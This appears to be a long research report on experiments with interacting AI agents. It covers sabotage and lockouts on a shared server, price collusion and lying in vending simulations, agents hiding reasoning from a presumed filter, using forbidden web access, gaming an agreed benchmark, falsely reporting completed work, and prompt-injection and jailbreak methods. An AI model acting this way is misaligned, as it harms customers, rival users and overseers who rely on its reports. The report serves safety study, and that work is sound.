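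At the clinic, the problem was often a failure to act. In 80 per cent of the cases where Opus 5's teams missed a patient whose details had arrived over several calls, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end. The agents tended to book a later day instead of moving a routine appointment, a practice the new instructions prohibited. The coordinator's 84 per cent comes from runs under the original instructions, so part of the improvement may reflect clearer instructions rather than better coordination.

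More communication didn't always help. In the clinic, Opus 5's agents had a success rate of 70 per cent when they could message each other, and 81 per cent when they couldn't but could still read shared patient notes. In CooperBench, a test of pairs of coding agents, the agents spent up to a fifth of their budget on messages, which reduced clashes between their edits but not failures. Pairs succeeded on 25 per cent of tasks, about half the rate of a single agent doing both jobs. That test used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are now old.

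In the computing environment, many agents did nothing. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen. Agents built on GPT-5.6 and Qwen stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher because the score added up everyone's completed work, without separately showing the losses of users whose jobs were stopped. Between two companies, the same act could look like an attack, and Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports outright sabotage between agents.

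*Aligning AI Teams* (Jones, 2026) found a similar loss of responsibility in teams of agents working on a common task. Agents in a team were less likely to look for safety problems, and more likely to ignore or explain away the ones they came across. Group chat didn't reliably solve this, but appointing one agent to lead on safety did.

Rival firms can't easily copy these solutions, because a coordinator would have to know both sides' secrets and a lead agent needs someone with authority to appoint it. Paliskara and colleagues acknowledge that systems that arise without a designer may have no lead. A shared platform could still require agents to read their messages before placing an order, since that rule doesn't depend on trust or a common boss.

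Some platforms could already do this. Paliskara and colleagues point to a DoorDash tool that lets several people's agents add to the same food order, and to Slack channels where different agents work alongside a team. They are releasing 74 of the scenarios as a benchmark called MAMUBench. Running all 74 once with a team of Opus 5 agents uses about 3.4 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process, so few outsiders will be able to repeat the tests on a large scale.

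### Bargaining for real goods

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents bought and sold employees' belongings. In December 2025, 69 employees each told Claude what they wanted to sell or buy and received a budget of $100. Their agents posted offers, haggled and closed deals in a shared chat channel without asking the employees for approval. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods in person.

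Anthropic ran the market four times, but only one run counted. In two of the runs, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much weaker model. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

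The owners hardly noticed the difference between the models. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated deals by Opus 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in another, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku. Tossing 28 coins would give a split at least that uneven about a third of the time.

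Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference. *Project Swap*, a later experiment in which employees exchanged books, also found that the choice of model affected negotiations more than instructions did, according to Anthropic. If this holds in business, a firm can't make up for a weaker model by telling it to bargain harder. But Anthropic was testing its own models on friendly colleagues who had little to lose, and professional buyers would probably write more detailed instructions.

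An agent can negotiate well and still buy the wrong thing. In *Project Deal*, one employee ended up with a snowboard identical to one he already owned. In *Project Swap*, each agent had only a five-minute chat to learn its owner's taste in books. Its ranking agreed with the owner's on 61 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The market fell short mainly because agents had too little information about their owners, not because they traded badly.

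### Bad terms and exceeded mandates

Agents also get worse deals than they could. Anthropic put an agent in charge of a small office shop, and it didn't take up a customer's offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online. The shop's customers were people, but Shekkizhar and colleagues found similar lapses in contract negotiations between agents. One seller's agent accepted the buyer's first offer of $17,400 because it was above the $16,000 minimum. The agent never raised another term, listed in its own files, that would have increased its principal's gain.

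Another seller's agent proposed extra terms and a price increase of $8,450. It had estimated that those terms were worth between $6,550 and $10,350 to the customer, so the customer could have ended up to $1,900 worse off. The agent never calculated this difference.

In 73 of 175 valid agreements, the two sides filed matching contracts but missed terms that would have made at least one of them better off without making the other worse off. These agreements still count as conflict under Hammond and colleagues' broad definition. Negotiations with two agents on each side scored lower than those with one on each side.

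Adding agents also creates more points at which a principal's limits can be lost. Agents sometimes dropped or loosened a price ceiling, a cap on renewal prices or a requirement for approval when they passed work to one another. In one sales task, the lead agent obtained a legal decision that capped renewal increases at 7 per cent, but never sent it to the agent that updated the customer's record.

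Other agents went ahead without the authority they needed. A specialist in a contract negotiation reported that a document was "Approved and filed", though its lead could find no record of approval. In a software release, the security agent blocked the new version because it couldn't rule out a malicious component. The release agent, which had refused to share the relevant file, approved the release anyway. The security agent was right but had no power to stop the release.

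A correct result can hide a breach of this kind. In one World Cup task, no agent was supposed to have web access, but one found that it could still search the web through the service that ran its model. The team received full marks.

### Governments, repeat business and human approval

None of these experiments had agents negotiate for opposing governments. Much of what governments know about each other comes from secret sources, so an agent would often have no document to ask for. Automatic checks would also be harder to arrange, because both governments would have to trust whoever ran them.

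The negotiations were also brief. A supplier that lies about its stock may lose a customer for years, but an agent in a single run has no future business to protect. Repeated dealing could make agents more honest, but it could also give sellers' agents time to learn to keep prices high together, as Calvano's programs did.

The agents' mistakes had no legal consequences either. A real supplier can sue a firm for breaking a contract, and a firm may have to honour a contract even if its terms are bad. According to Anthropic, the legal frameworks for AI models that trade on people's behalf don't yet exist. Firms may therefore set stricter limits on their agents than the researchers did, or may have to go to court to settle what their agents committed them to.

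Human review is the easiest of these to add. Anthropic deliberately left it out of *Project Deal*, and states that people shouldn't use agents this way in the real world. An owner asked to approve each purchase would have spotted the second snowboard. But owners with the weaker model thought their deals were fair even after seeing the results of all four runs, so approval alone might not have protected them from a poor price.

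## Experiments on agents with incompatible orders in a shared system

Agents that can only exchange messages may mislead each other, but agents that can alter the same computer can also undo each other's work. In August 2026 Anthropic published experiments on groups of its Claude models. In one experiment, three agents received orders, at most one of which could succeed.

### Three agents, one server

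In each episode, three copies of one model had access to a separate machine that held a backend written in Python. One agent had orders to move the backend to Go, another to Rust and the third to TypeScript. At the start, none of them knew about the others. The researchers ran 120 four-hour episodes per model. They based the setup on behaviour they had seen from agents in real use.

The agents soon noticed that something was interfering with their changes, and every model tested quickly concluded that somebody was obstructing it on purpose. They misread the motive, since each rival was only following its own orders. The mistake set off a spiral much like the one Jervis describes between states.

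The agents then began to stop each other's programs. They automated this to stop a rival's program again whenever it restarted. They also disguised their own programs, sometimes as another agent's. Some of the malicious code copied itself.

Agents then used administrator rights to lock the others out of the machine. One Mythos Preview agent reasoned that a lockout was "very aggressive" and could harm real colleagues, but weighed this against an endless contest that would leave the live service unusable. Any of the three agents could have justified a lockout this way, because all three were keeping the contest going.

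Anthropic sorted the episodes into four groups by how they ended. An episode ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a way to stop. The fourth group was episodes that never settled. In many of the truces, the agents worked out that the others had conflicting orders and no hostile intent. They apologised in shared files or in notes attached to their code, removed the malicious programs and asked for a human to step in. An Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had not.

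### What the 98 per cent truce rate measures

Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 per cent of its episodes, or about 118 of 120. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, and dozens were still unresolved after four hours. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly settled within two hours. Anthropic attributes the older models' results to their repeated failure to consider what the other agents were trying to do.

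The 98 per cent figure describes only how the episodes ended. According to Anthropic, Mythos-class models often locked the other agents out before they resolved the conflict. The truces include some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 in which one agent ended the contest by force, then reversed this and agreed a truce. Anthropic doesn't say how many of these there were, so the figure doesn't show how many Mythos 5 episodes were peaceful throughout. There may have been few, since sabotage was common to every model.

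More capable models can also take forceful action faster, and Anthropic treats skill and willingness to cooperate as separate traits. If the agents worked for different firms, the lockout could matter more than the truce, because a company that suddenly lost access to a shared server would probably call in its security staff before any apology arrived.

### Whether the users got what they asked for

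When all three agents stopped and asked for help, no user got a finished migration, but the users could resolve the conflict themselves.

In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents settled the choice of language for their users by agreeing to compare each version's performance and let the winner keep the program. In one case, the Rust agent proposed the contest after noting that Rust would probably win. It looked for measures that seemed neutral but favoured Rust, and reminded itself not to be seen as "metric shopping". The Go and TypeScript agents lost and gave up what their users had asked for.

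A contest is a sensible way to award a prize that nobody can divide. Fearon's two sides could similarly draw lots, but in his examples the parties themselves accept the procedure. Here the agents accepted it on behalf of users who knew nothing about it, and one agent had picked a test it expected to win. A commentary on the experiments, *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), raises this problem in its title.

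An agent that used force could give its user exactly what they had ordered. A user who checked only whether the migration was finished would rate the agent that made peace below the one that locked out its rivals, and would probably use the latter again. Hammond and colleagues include such selection pressures in their list of risk factors.

It is less clear whether the users learned of the sabotage. According to the headline of VentureBeat's *Three Claude agents given conflicting orders sabotaged each other*, the agents didn't tell them, but Anthropic reports no such finding. The agents that made truces often left written admissions that a user could have read, but Anthropic didn't publish how many told their users directly.

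VentureBeat may have drawn on a separate test that its article also mentions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 includes results from the UK AI Security Institute, which gave models a record of an agent already sabotaging AI safety research. Mythos 5 continued the sabotage 14 per cent of the time. In 69 per cent of those cases where the record included reasoning, its own reasoning didn't match its output. That is worrying, but we can learn little from it about agents that started a fight over a server themselves.

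### An accident with the same model

The system card, published two months before the experiments, also describes a real case. Anthropic, which monitors most of its internal traffic, found that Mythos 5 agents working on maths problems had sometimes started by mistake in the same working directory. They shared files, tools and a limit on how many requests they could send. Many of them shut down the others and used disguised names, decoys and background programs to try to avoid being shut down themselves.

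Nobody had given these agents incompatible orders. They could have finished by taking turns, so this was closer to miscoordination than to conflict.

Agents on the shared server mistook other agents doing their own jobs for enemies. In the maths case, some agents instead wrongly assumed that a safety filter was scanning their reasoning for keywords and stopping their programs, so they switched to what they called a "disguised vocabulary". The second mistake may be more harmful to the owner, because it makes an agent's records harder to read when someone needs them to find out what went wrong.

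Anthropic mentions no truce in this case, although it involved the same model that nearly always reached one in the later experiment. Agents that blamed a filter would not have known there was anyone to negotiate with. This was the only such case the monitoring found, and a single company could prevent a repeat by giving each agent its own directory.

### Price agreements

An agreement between agents can also harm people outside it. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a pricing game and told each to maximise its own profit. In this kind of game, known as Bertrand competition, customers buy from the cheapest seller, so competing sellers should undercut each other until the price is close to cost. Each agent's wholesale cost was 10.

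The agents began to collude almost at once when they had a private channel. In the first round, one wrote that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by the third they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When the researchers removed all direct communication, the agents used a public list of offers to match each other's prices to the penny.

Anthropic's sellers colluded far sooner than Calvano's pricing programs, and without the encouragement that Shekkizhar and colleagues' agents needed. The sellers may have needed no encouragement because they met repeatedly and could expect to profit from an agreement for longer.

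The evidence from the silent version is weaker. Sellers in full competition would also charge identical prices, at or near cost, and Anthropic doesn't state how far above cost these prices were.

### Vending-Bench Arena

In Vending-Bench Arena, a longer business simulation by the company Andon Labs, each agent runs a vending machine at the same location for a simulated year and can email its competitors. The agents are told that only the most profitable will continue after the year and that the others will be shut down. In February 2026, Futurism reported that Opus 4.6 had formed a price cartel and steered rivals towards expensive suppliers.

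Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview had also lied about refunds or used their hold over a competitor's supplies to dictate its prices, but that Opus 4.8 did neither. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices. In one run it accepted an agreement, raised its main drinks prices by about 34 per cent, and later noted that the collusion had "held perfectly". It often threatened a price war against anyone who undercut the agreed price.

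When Opus 4.8 declined to act unethically, it usually seemed to be avoiding punishment. Andon Labs contrasts this with Sonnet 4.5, an earlier model that refused to collude on ethical grounds. An agent that is honest only because it expects dishonesty to be caught may behave worse in an unsupervised market.

Training probably explains part of the change. Anthropic had trained Opus 4.7 on business skills and on dealing with hostile agents, found that this training had contributed to misbehaviour, and left it out for Opus 4.8. The new model was also much easier to cheat, sending roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had and paying suppliers about twice as much. The dropped training may not account for all of this, because the two models differ in other ways. Firms would want an agent that resists fraud without committing it, which may be hard to train.

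The improvement in conduct didn't last. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a cheaper competing offer and planned to make a rival depend on it for stock. It was the only model to initiate price collusion in an Arena round against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a gap at least this wide would still appear by chance about one time in ten.

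Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8, which gave it more chances to collude. Even after adjusting for this, Anthropic estimates that its rate of collusion was more than double that of Opus 4.8. Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then did it anyway and called it "market stabilization". It often reasoned that nothing in a simulation could hurt real people, so the results may overstate what it would do in a real shop. It refused to commit insurance fraud, even under pressure.

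Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5 with extra safeguards, and those safeguards never switched it to another model during the tests. The same underlying model therefore started the cartel and had the best truce record on the shared server. Both results depend on persuading rivals to agree, but the truce stopped the damage on the server, while a cartel between vending machines makes customers pay more.

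Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot's Kimi K3 took part in a round of a simulated vending competition reported in August 2026. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that the models emailed each other under pseudonyms, and that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price but soon sold below it. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), Opus 5 invented bids from suppliers and finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

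Broken deals are hard to judge here because a seller that abandons a price agreement cheats its partners but may lower prices for customers. Firms that need to rely on each other's promises would still want to know how easily an agent breaks one, though every agent had a reason to do so under the rule that only the most profitable survive.

### Copies that make the same choice

Copies of one model often do the same thing in situations where people tend to act differently from one another. When Anthropic started 30 agents at once on a shared software project, 18 of them gave a new branch of the code the same name. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When another group was asked to build something impressive, over half of the agents chose one of two kinds of program, and those with similar projects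 ran into similar failures even though they could have warned each other.

This does more harm when the agents compete for something scarce. In one experiment, agents with no way to coordinate had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity. They flooded it with automatic requests, up to 30 a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, agents that could talk to each other settled on the same strategy and then all defected at the same time, which ruined their scores.

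Firms that have never dealt with each other could cause a similar jam if they use the same model to book from the same supplier. Anthropic expects real agents to vary more than its test agents did, because they will have different instructions and histories and won't all be Claude. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents agree on rules, but this would also make it easier for sellers' agents to fix prices.

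### Whom an agent believes

Another experiment tested whether agents notice a liar. An agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it couldn't see. It relied on reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the agent that any scout might be unreliable. The scouts' reports partly overlapped, so a false report would eventually contradict an honest one.

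As the liar lied more often, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85 per cent, while the Sonnet models' fell to about 62 per cent. Newer models generally did better. But an agent dealing with another firm often has only one source, like the shopper's agent that was told there were only two tents, so it can't find a liar by comparing reports.

Agents can also make the opposite mistake and ignore someone who is right. In one experiment, groups of four agents chose between two options, for instance in hiring or buying property. The facts they all shared favoured the worse option, while individual agents held private facts that favoured the better one. Over 400 episodes per model, Mythos 5 groups voted for the better option about 85 per cent of the time, and groups of the other models did so 17 to 36 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. A single agent with all the facts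 was right nearly every time, so the groups failed because members didn't share what they knew or didn't persuade the rest.

Anthropic points out that making a model generally more suspicious or more trusting would fix one problem and worsen the other. Mythos 5 did well on both tests, which suggests that a model can get better at telling the two situations apart.

### Large groups on one project

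Agents with the same goal can also interfere with each other's work. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. In the largest groups, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, but few reached the final version because the changes often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes in, mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 worked on shared files and still got its changes in.

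All the games were bad, and assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference. The benefit of a lead agent in Paliskara and colleagues' computing-budget test may therefore not extend to large, open-ended projects.

Cooperation was easier when no agent depended on another's work. A group of 45 Mythos Preview agents searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws, shared notes on a forum and reviewed each other's findings. The group found 266 flaws, while agents working separately found 21. But the group processed about four times as much text, and roughly half of its findings were outside the code that the separate agents had been told to search. In the code that both searched, the group and the separate agents found about as many flaws for the same amount of processing.

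### How far the server experiment reaches

All the agents on the shared server came from one developer, and the three in each episode were copies of the same model. This may have made truces easier, because an agent could often predict roughly what a rival would do by considering what it would do in the rival's place. In the nearest comparison, the vending round with three developers, agreements were fragile, but the rules also rewarded betrayal. Running the server experiment with a different developer's model in each role would separate the effect of shared models from the effect of the rules.

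The agents could also do more to each other than most rivals could, because two competing firms would seldom both have administrator rights on one machine. A firm and its contractor might, or two departments that order changes to the same system without telling each other. In TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war*, the security researcher Jeremiah Fowler says two agents could cause an incident simply because neither understands the other's intent or authority. He recommends giving agents only the permissions a task needs and requiring human approval for sensitive actions. These measures would have prevented the lockouts, though the agents could still have kept replacing each other's versions.

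No agent represented a government. Governments rarely share a server by choice, but their agents could meet inside a third party's network that both governments had broken into. An agent that locked the other out might be doing what its government wanted, and neither government would likely answer a request for help.

Nobody gave three human programmers the same orders, so we don't know how much of the escalation is specific to AI. Human programmers would probably have asked around before sabotaging anyone. Anthropic also reports no episodes in which the orders told an agent what to do if someone else was changing the same program. An instruction to stop and ask might have prevented much of the sabotage with almost no downside. Within one company, the question would go to a manager who could cancel two of the three orders, but two firms would have to decide in advance who answers it.

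## Tests of agents being hijacked or misled by outsiders

Every agent on Anthropic's shared server was following its own principal's orders. But an outsider can get an agent to follow orders its principal never gave, sometimes just by sending it something to read.

### Why reading a message is risky

A language model takes in everything as one stream of text and predicts the next token. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with databases. A programmer can specify which part of a database query is a command and which is data, such as a customer's name, and the database will never run the name as a command. A language model has no such boundary between instructions and data. Developers can label a passage as data or train the model to give it less weight, but David C thinks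 they may never be able to rule out prompt injection completely.

Suppose a ministry's purchasing agent asks three suppliers for quotes on 500 chairs. One supplier's agent sends a price, a delivery date and a sentence asking any software that reads the quote to rank it first. The purchasing agent's software gives the model the ministry's instructions and the three quotes as one text. The model should treat the sentence as part of the quote, like the price. But the sentence is worded as an instruction, and the ministry also asked for a ranking, so the model may put this supplier first even though its chairs cost more. If it does, the official who reads the ranking sees what looks like an ordinary recommendation.

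Nobody had to break into a computer, because the supplier's agent was allowed to send a quote and the ministry's agent was allowed to rank it. The harm depends on what else the ministry's agent can do. If it can only rank quotes, the ministry overpays for chairs, but if it can also pay invoices, the ministry could lose far more. David C recommends that while a model processes text from someone, it should have only that person's privileges. The ministry could also let the model extract the prices and have an ordinary program rank them.

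### How often it works

The largest set of figures comes from a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan with AI developers and British and American government institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and, in most scenarios, leave no sign of this in its final answer. In one scenario, the attack had to make the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the user's summary.

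About 3 per cent of attempts succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even at the lowest rate, an attacker who made 200 attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts were independent.

Developers have since released newer models. Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound for attacks with a single message, because participants could see the agent's conversation and knew which action to trigger. Real outsiders usually know less. But the average includes failed attempts by beginners, so a skilled attacker with the same information might do better.

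### Agents of Chaos

*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes a two-week test in February 2026 in which twenty AI researchers attacked six agents in any way they liked. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account, lasting memory and access to the chat service Discord. Four agents ran on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6, all inside the open-source harness OpenClaw. Most of the people who wrote to each agent were not its owner.

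The agents often obeyed people who were not their owners. Two agents carried out most of the file operations that a non-owner requested, although the work did not benefit their owner. Another agent, Ash, detected a researcher posing as its owner in a channel where the two had already talked. In a new channel, where Ash had no record of that conversation, it accepted the impostor as its owner, deleted its own memory and instruction files, and gave them administrative access. Checking the impostor's permanent Discord account number against the owner's could have prevented this.

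A different researcher persuaded Ash to adopt rules kept in a document that the researcher could edit. Ash refused about half of the harmful orders that later appeared there, but complied after the researcher reworded them. It tried to shut down other agents and removed people from the Discord server. It also sent another agent a link to the document without being asked, which could have let the researcher influence that agent too.

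Agents also gave away their owners' data. Ash sent someone other than its owner a list of 124 emails, then the full text of nine that had nothing to do with that person. An agent called Jarvis refused to reveal a social security number when asked for it, but when a request didn't mention the number, Jarvis passed on the email that contained it, along with bank details.

Some agents reported work that they hadn't done. Ash told a researcher that it had deleted a secret from its email. It had actually wiped its own email program, and its owner found the message still on the provider's server. Another firm, without access to that server, would have had to rely on what Ash said. In another case, Ash said more than a dozen times that it would stop replying, but kept replying.

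In other cases the agents resisted. Ash refused to forge an email's sender address, and Jarvis refused to alter the emails it had leaked. Another agent decoded a hidden message it had been asked to broadcast, recognised it as an attack on other agents, and refused to send it.

Doug and Mira, the two Claude agents, rejected an email claiming that an impostor had taken over their owner's accounts. But they checked the claim by messaging the owner's Discord account, which the impostor would have controlled if the claim were true. On another occasion, Doug refused a file request that Mira had granted, and warned Mira about it. Mira promised to refuse such requests in future, but the researchers found no lasting record of the promise in Mira's memory files.

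In one case that involved no attacker, replies from an agent built on Kimi K2.5 broke off with an "unknown error" when the agent wrote about a jailed Hong Kong publisher. A ministry that relies on a foreign model might not find out that the provider limits what its agent can report.

Shapira and colleagues set out only to show that attacks are possible, and one success is enough for that. They didn't estimate how often agents fail, and they left out some unsuccessful attempts. They also didn't test both models against the same attacks, so the study can't show which is safer. The cases where an agent resisted are weaker evidence than the failures, because a later attempt may succeed. Several researchers failed to impersonate Ash's owner before one managed it.

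The set-up also went against OpenClaw's security advice, which is not to give untrusted people direct access to an agent's chat channels. A firm could avoid some of these failures by following that advice, but an agent that deals with other firms still has to read what they send.

### Instructions that spread from agent to agent

When one agent's output becomes another's input, a malicious instruction can spread beyond the agent that first read it. Cohen and colleagues built an email worm on this principle, and later the same year Lee and Tiwari (2024) were the first to show such spread within a team of language-model agents. Single defences did little to stop it, but the two best combinations cut the attack's success rate to 0 and 3 per cent. The tests used GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, which are now old models.

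*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports a similar improvement in a system of six agents. Four changes to the system's design reduced the success rate across 14 kinds of injection attack from 31.2 to 4.2 per cent. Two firms whose agents meet could rarely make such changes, because neither controls the whole system.

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied ideas that spread by persuasion. In the first experiment, six agents shared a coding project, and the researchers gave one of them a belief and the aim of spreading it. A group of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents took up whale welfare and began writing software to translate whale calls. Belief in AI supremacy spread among agents built on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5, but not among those built on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4.

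The converted agents rarely did anything seriously harmful. In 1 of 20 trials with Gemini 3 Flash, they tried to change settings on the cloud machine they ran on. They more often discussed converting or "purging" agents that hadn't joined them.

The second experiment was closer to contact between strangers. Agents met in pairs, and after each meeting the software erased the conversation and kept only the agents' files. The researchers also tested instructions to carry out specific actions, such as running an unknown program. Agents passed these instructions on in 55 per cent of attempts if they had copied them into the file loaded at every start, but in only 17 per cent if they had saved them elsewhere. An infection grows if each carrier infects more than one other agent on average, which would take two meetings per agent at the higher rate and six at the lower.

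Beliefs often changed as they spread. A message about American dominance eventually became a note that agents depend on a common type of chip and the Linux operating system.

A short warning about self-spreading ideas, added to an agent's instructions, stopped almost all of this. It still worked when the researchers tried to develop new messages to get past it, and some warned agents persuaded infected ones to remove the instructions. An owner can add such a warning without the other side's cooperation, which makes it more practical between firms than a shared coordinator. But the warning was written for self-spreading ideas, and the request hidden in the chair supplier's quote isn't designed to spread.

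Messages were also much harder to spread on a simulated social network, where agents were more suspicious of posts and each repost diluted the message. The only attempt that had moderate success combined the message with ordinary malware. Papadopoulos and colleagues also found several attempts to spread such messages on the real Moltbook, but no evidence that any had spread very successfully.

### A bias that no message mentions

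A warning may not help if the agents never discuss the idea that is spreading. *Thought Virus* (Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues, 2026) used odd associations that models pick up in training. In one small model, for example, talking about a certain three-digit number makes "lion" a more likely answer to a question about favourite animals. The researchers told the first of six agents to love such a number and pass that love on. They discarded the few conversations that mentioned the associated animal.

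Numbers associated with lions made the first agent about 20 times as likely to name a lion as random numbers did, and the sixth agent about twice as likely. The effect was still statistically significant at the sixth agent for only three of the ten animals tested.

In *Thought Virus*, the hidden bias had a tiny effect on truthfulness. In a chain of three agents, the third agent's accuracy was on average 0.4 percentage points lower with numbers linked to wrong answers than with numbers linked to right answers. Accuracy was nearly five points below normal with either kind of number, so the conversation itself apparently lowered accuracy far more than the hidden bias did. The milder subtitle in the ICML conference listing, about "spreading subliminal biases", fits these results better than the preprint's, which has "viral misalignment".

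Weckbecker and colleagues argue that this kind of bias would get past filters and rewording, but they tested no defences. The associations differ between models, so the bias should weaken when a message reaches a firm that uses a different model. The first agent received its bias through its owner's standing instructions, which an outsider normally can't edit.

Anderson, of the Cooperative AI Foundation, compares these studies in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026) and judges that open persuasion is currently easy to stop, but that hidden associations would be much harder to filter. Anderson adds that realistic spread may be hard to simulate, so open persuasion could look less dangerous than it is.

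### Blaming the wrong owner

A hijacked agent acts with its owner's credentials. Suppose the text in the chair supplier's quote had instead made the ministry's agent send hundreds of false cancellations to a shipping company abroad. The company's logs would show valid requests from the ministry's agent. An agent identifier would confirm where the requests came from, but not who had prompted them. The company, or its government, might then retaliate against the ministry while the supplier escaped notice.

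The ministry might not know what had happened either, since the successful attacks in the competition usually left no sign in the agent's final answer. It would honestly deny responsibility, but the logs would seem to show that it was lying. Even if it discovered the hijacking and said so, it might not be believed, because a government that had ordered the agent's actions would also claim that the agent had been hijacked. The accidents in Payne's war games posed the same problem.

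Shapira and colleagues recorded two small cases of this kind. In one, a researcher posing as the owner of the agent Ash had it send its contacts an urgent, defamatory warning about a named person. The warning went out under Ash's name, and several contacts soon asked about it. In the other, someone else's agent put Ash on a public "arrests" list, accusing it of deleting a researcher's password without permission, although the researcher had asked for the deletion.

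Neither case led to retaliation, and no published experiment seems to require an agent under attack to work out whether its attacker was hijacked. The closest evidence is the game in which GPT-5.2 treated a random accident by Claude as a sign of Claude's character.

Good records would defend the ministry better than a denial. David C advises owners to consider logging all the model's inputs and outputs, and to investigate failed actions, because an attacker will probably need several tries. Attacks in the competition failed about 30 times for every success, on average. The ministry could show the shipping company the quote that contained the order, along with any earlier attempts, though the company would still have to believe that the ministry hadn't written them itself.

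## Incidents in which agents attacked outside organisations

AI agents have also attacked real organisations. In a campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, people ordered the attacks. In two incidents in July 2026, agents taking security tests attacked outside organisations to pass, although nobody had told them to. No third party had hijacked the agents in any of these cases.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

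In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a group was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to break into other organisations' networks. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) calls the group GTG-1002 and describes it as sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

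Human operators picked the targets, and Claude agents then mapped the networks, looked for weaknesses, tested stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. The operators got Claude to cooperate largely by claiming to work for security firms that were testing defences. They also approved the break-ins, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of data to take.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one example, Claude worked on a break-in for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving it. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting data from a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes. People accounted for at most about 14 per cent of the working time in these examples. But this leaves out the time they spent building the software that directed Claude, and they used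 their few minutes of review to decide whether an attack went ahead. Anthropic's description of an attack "largely executed without human intervention" is therefore a little too strong.

Claude also made mistakes that hampered the attackers. It claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a critical discovery, so the operators had to check everything it reported. The agents in Shapira and colleagues' test also reported work they hadn't done, but Claude's false reports helped the victims.

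Anthropic spent ten days tracing the operation and banned accounts as it found them. It also notified the authorities and some of the affected organisations. It gives no estimate of the victims' losses.

Outsiders can't verify most of this account. Anthropic names no victims and publishes none of the technical traces, such as network addresses, that other defenders could look for in their own logs. It doesn't explain how it connected the group to the Chinese state. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers and their methods, is more cautious and describes the group as having a "likely China nexus", which could mean something looser than state sponsorship. Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude. It also has a commercial interest, since its report recommends AI for cyber defence, though admitting that attackers used its product could hurt its reputation.

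Anthropic later tracked other groups. The malware catalogue Malpedia lists 37 labels for other actors under Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026, but the labels alone don't show how many of these actors ran similar campaigns.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, and a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and didn't intend to release. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without access to the internet.

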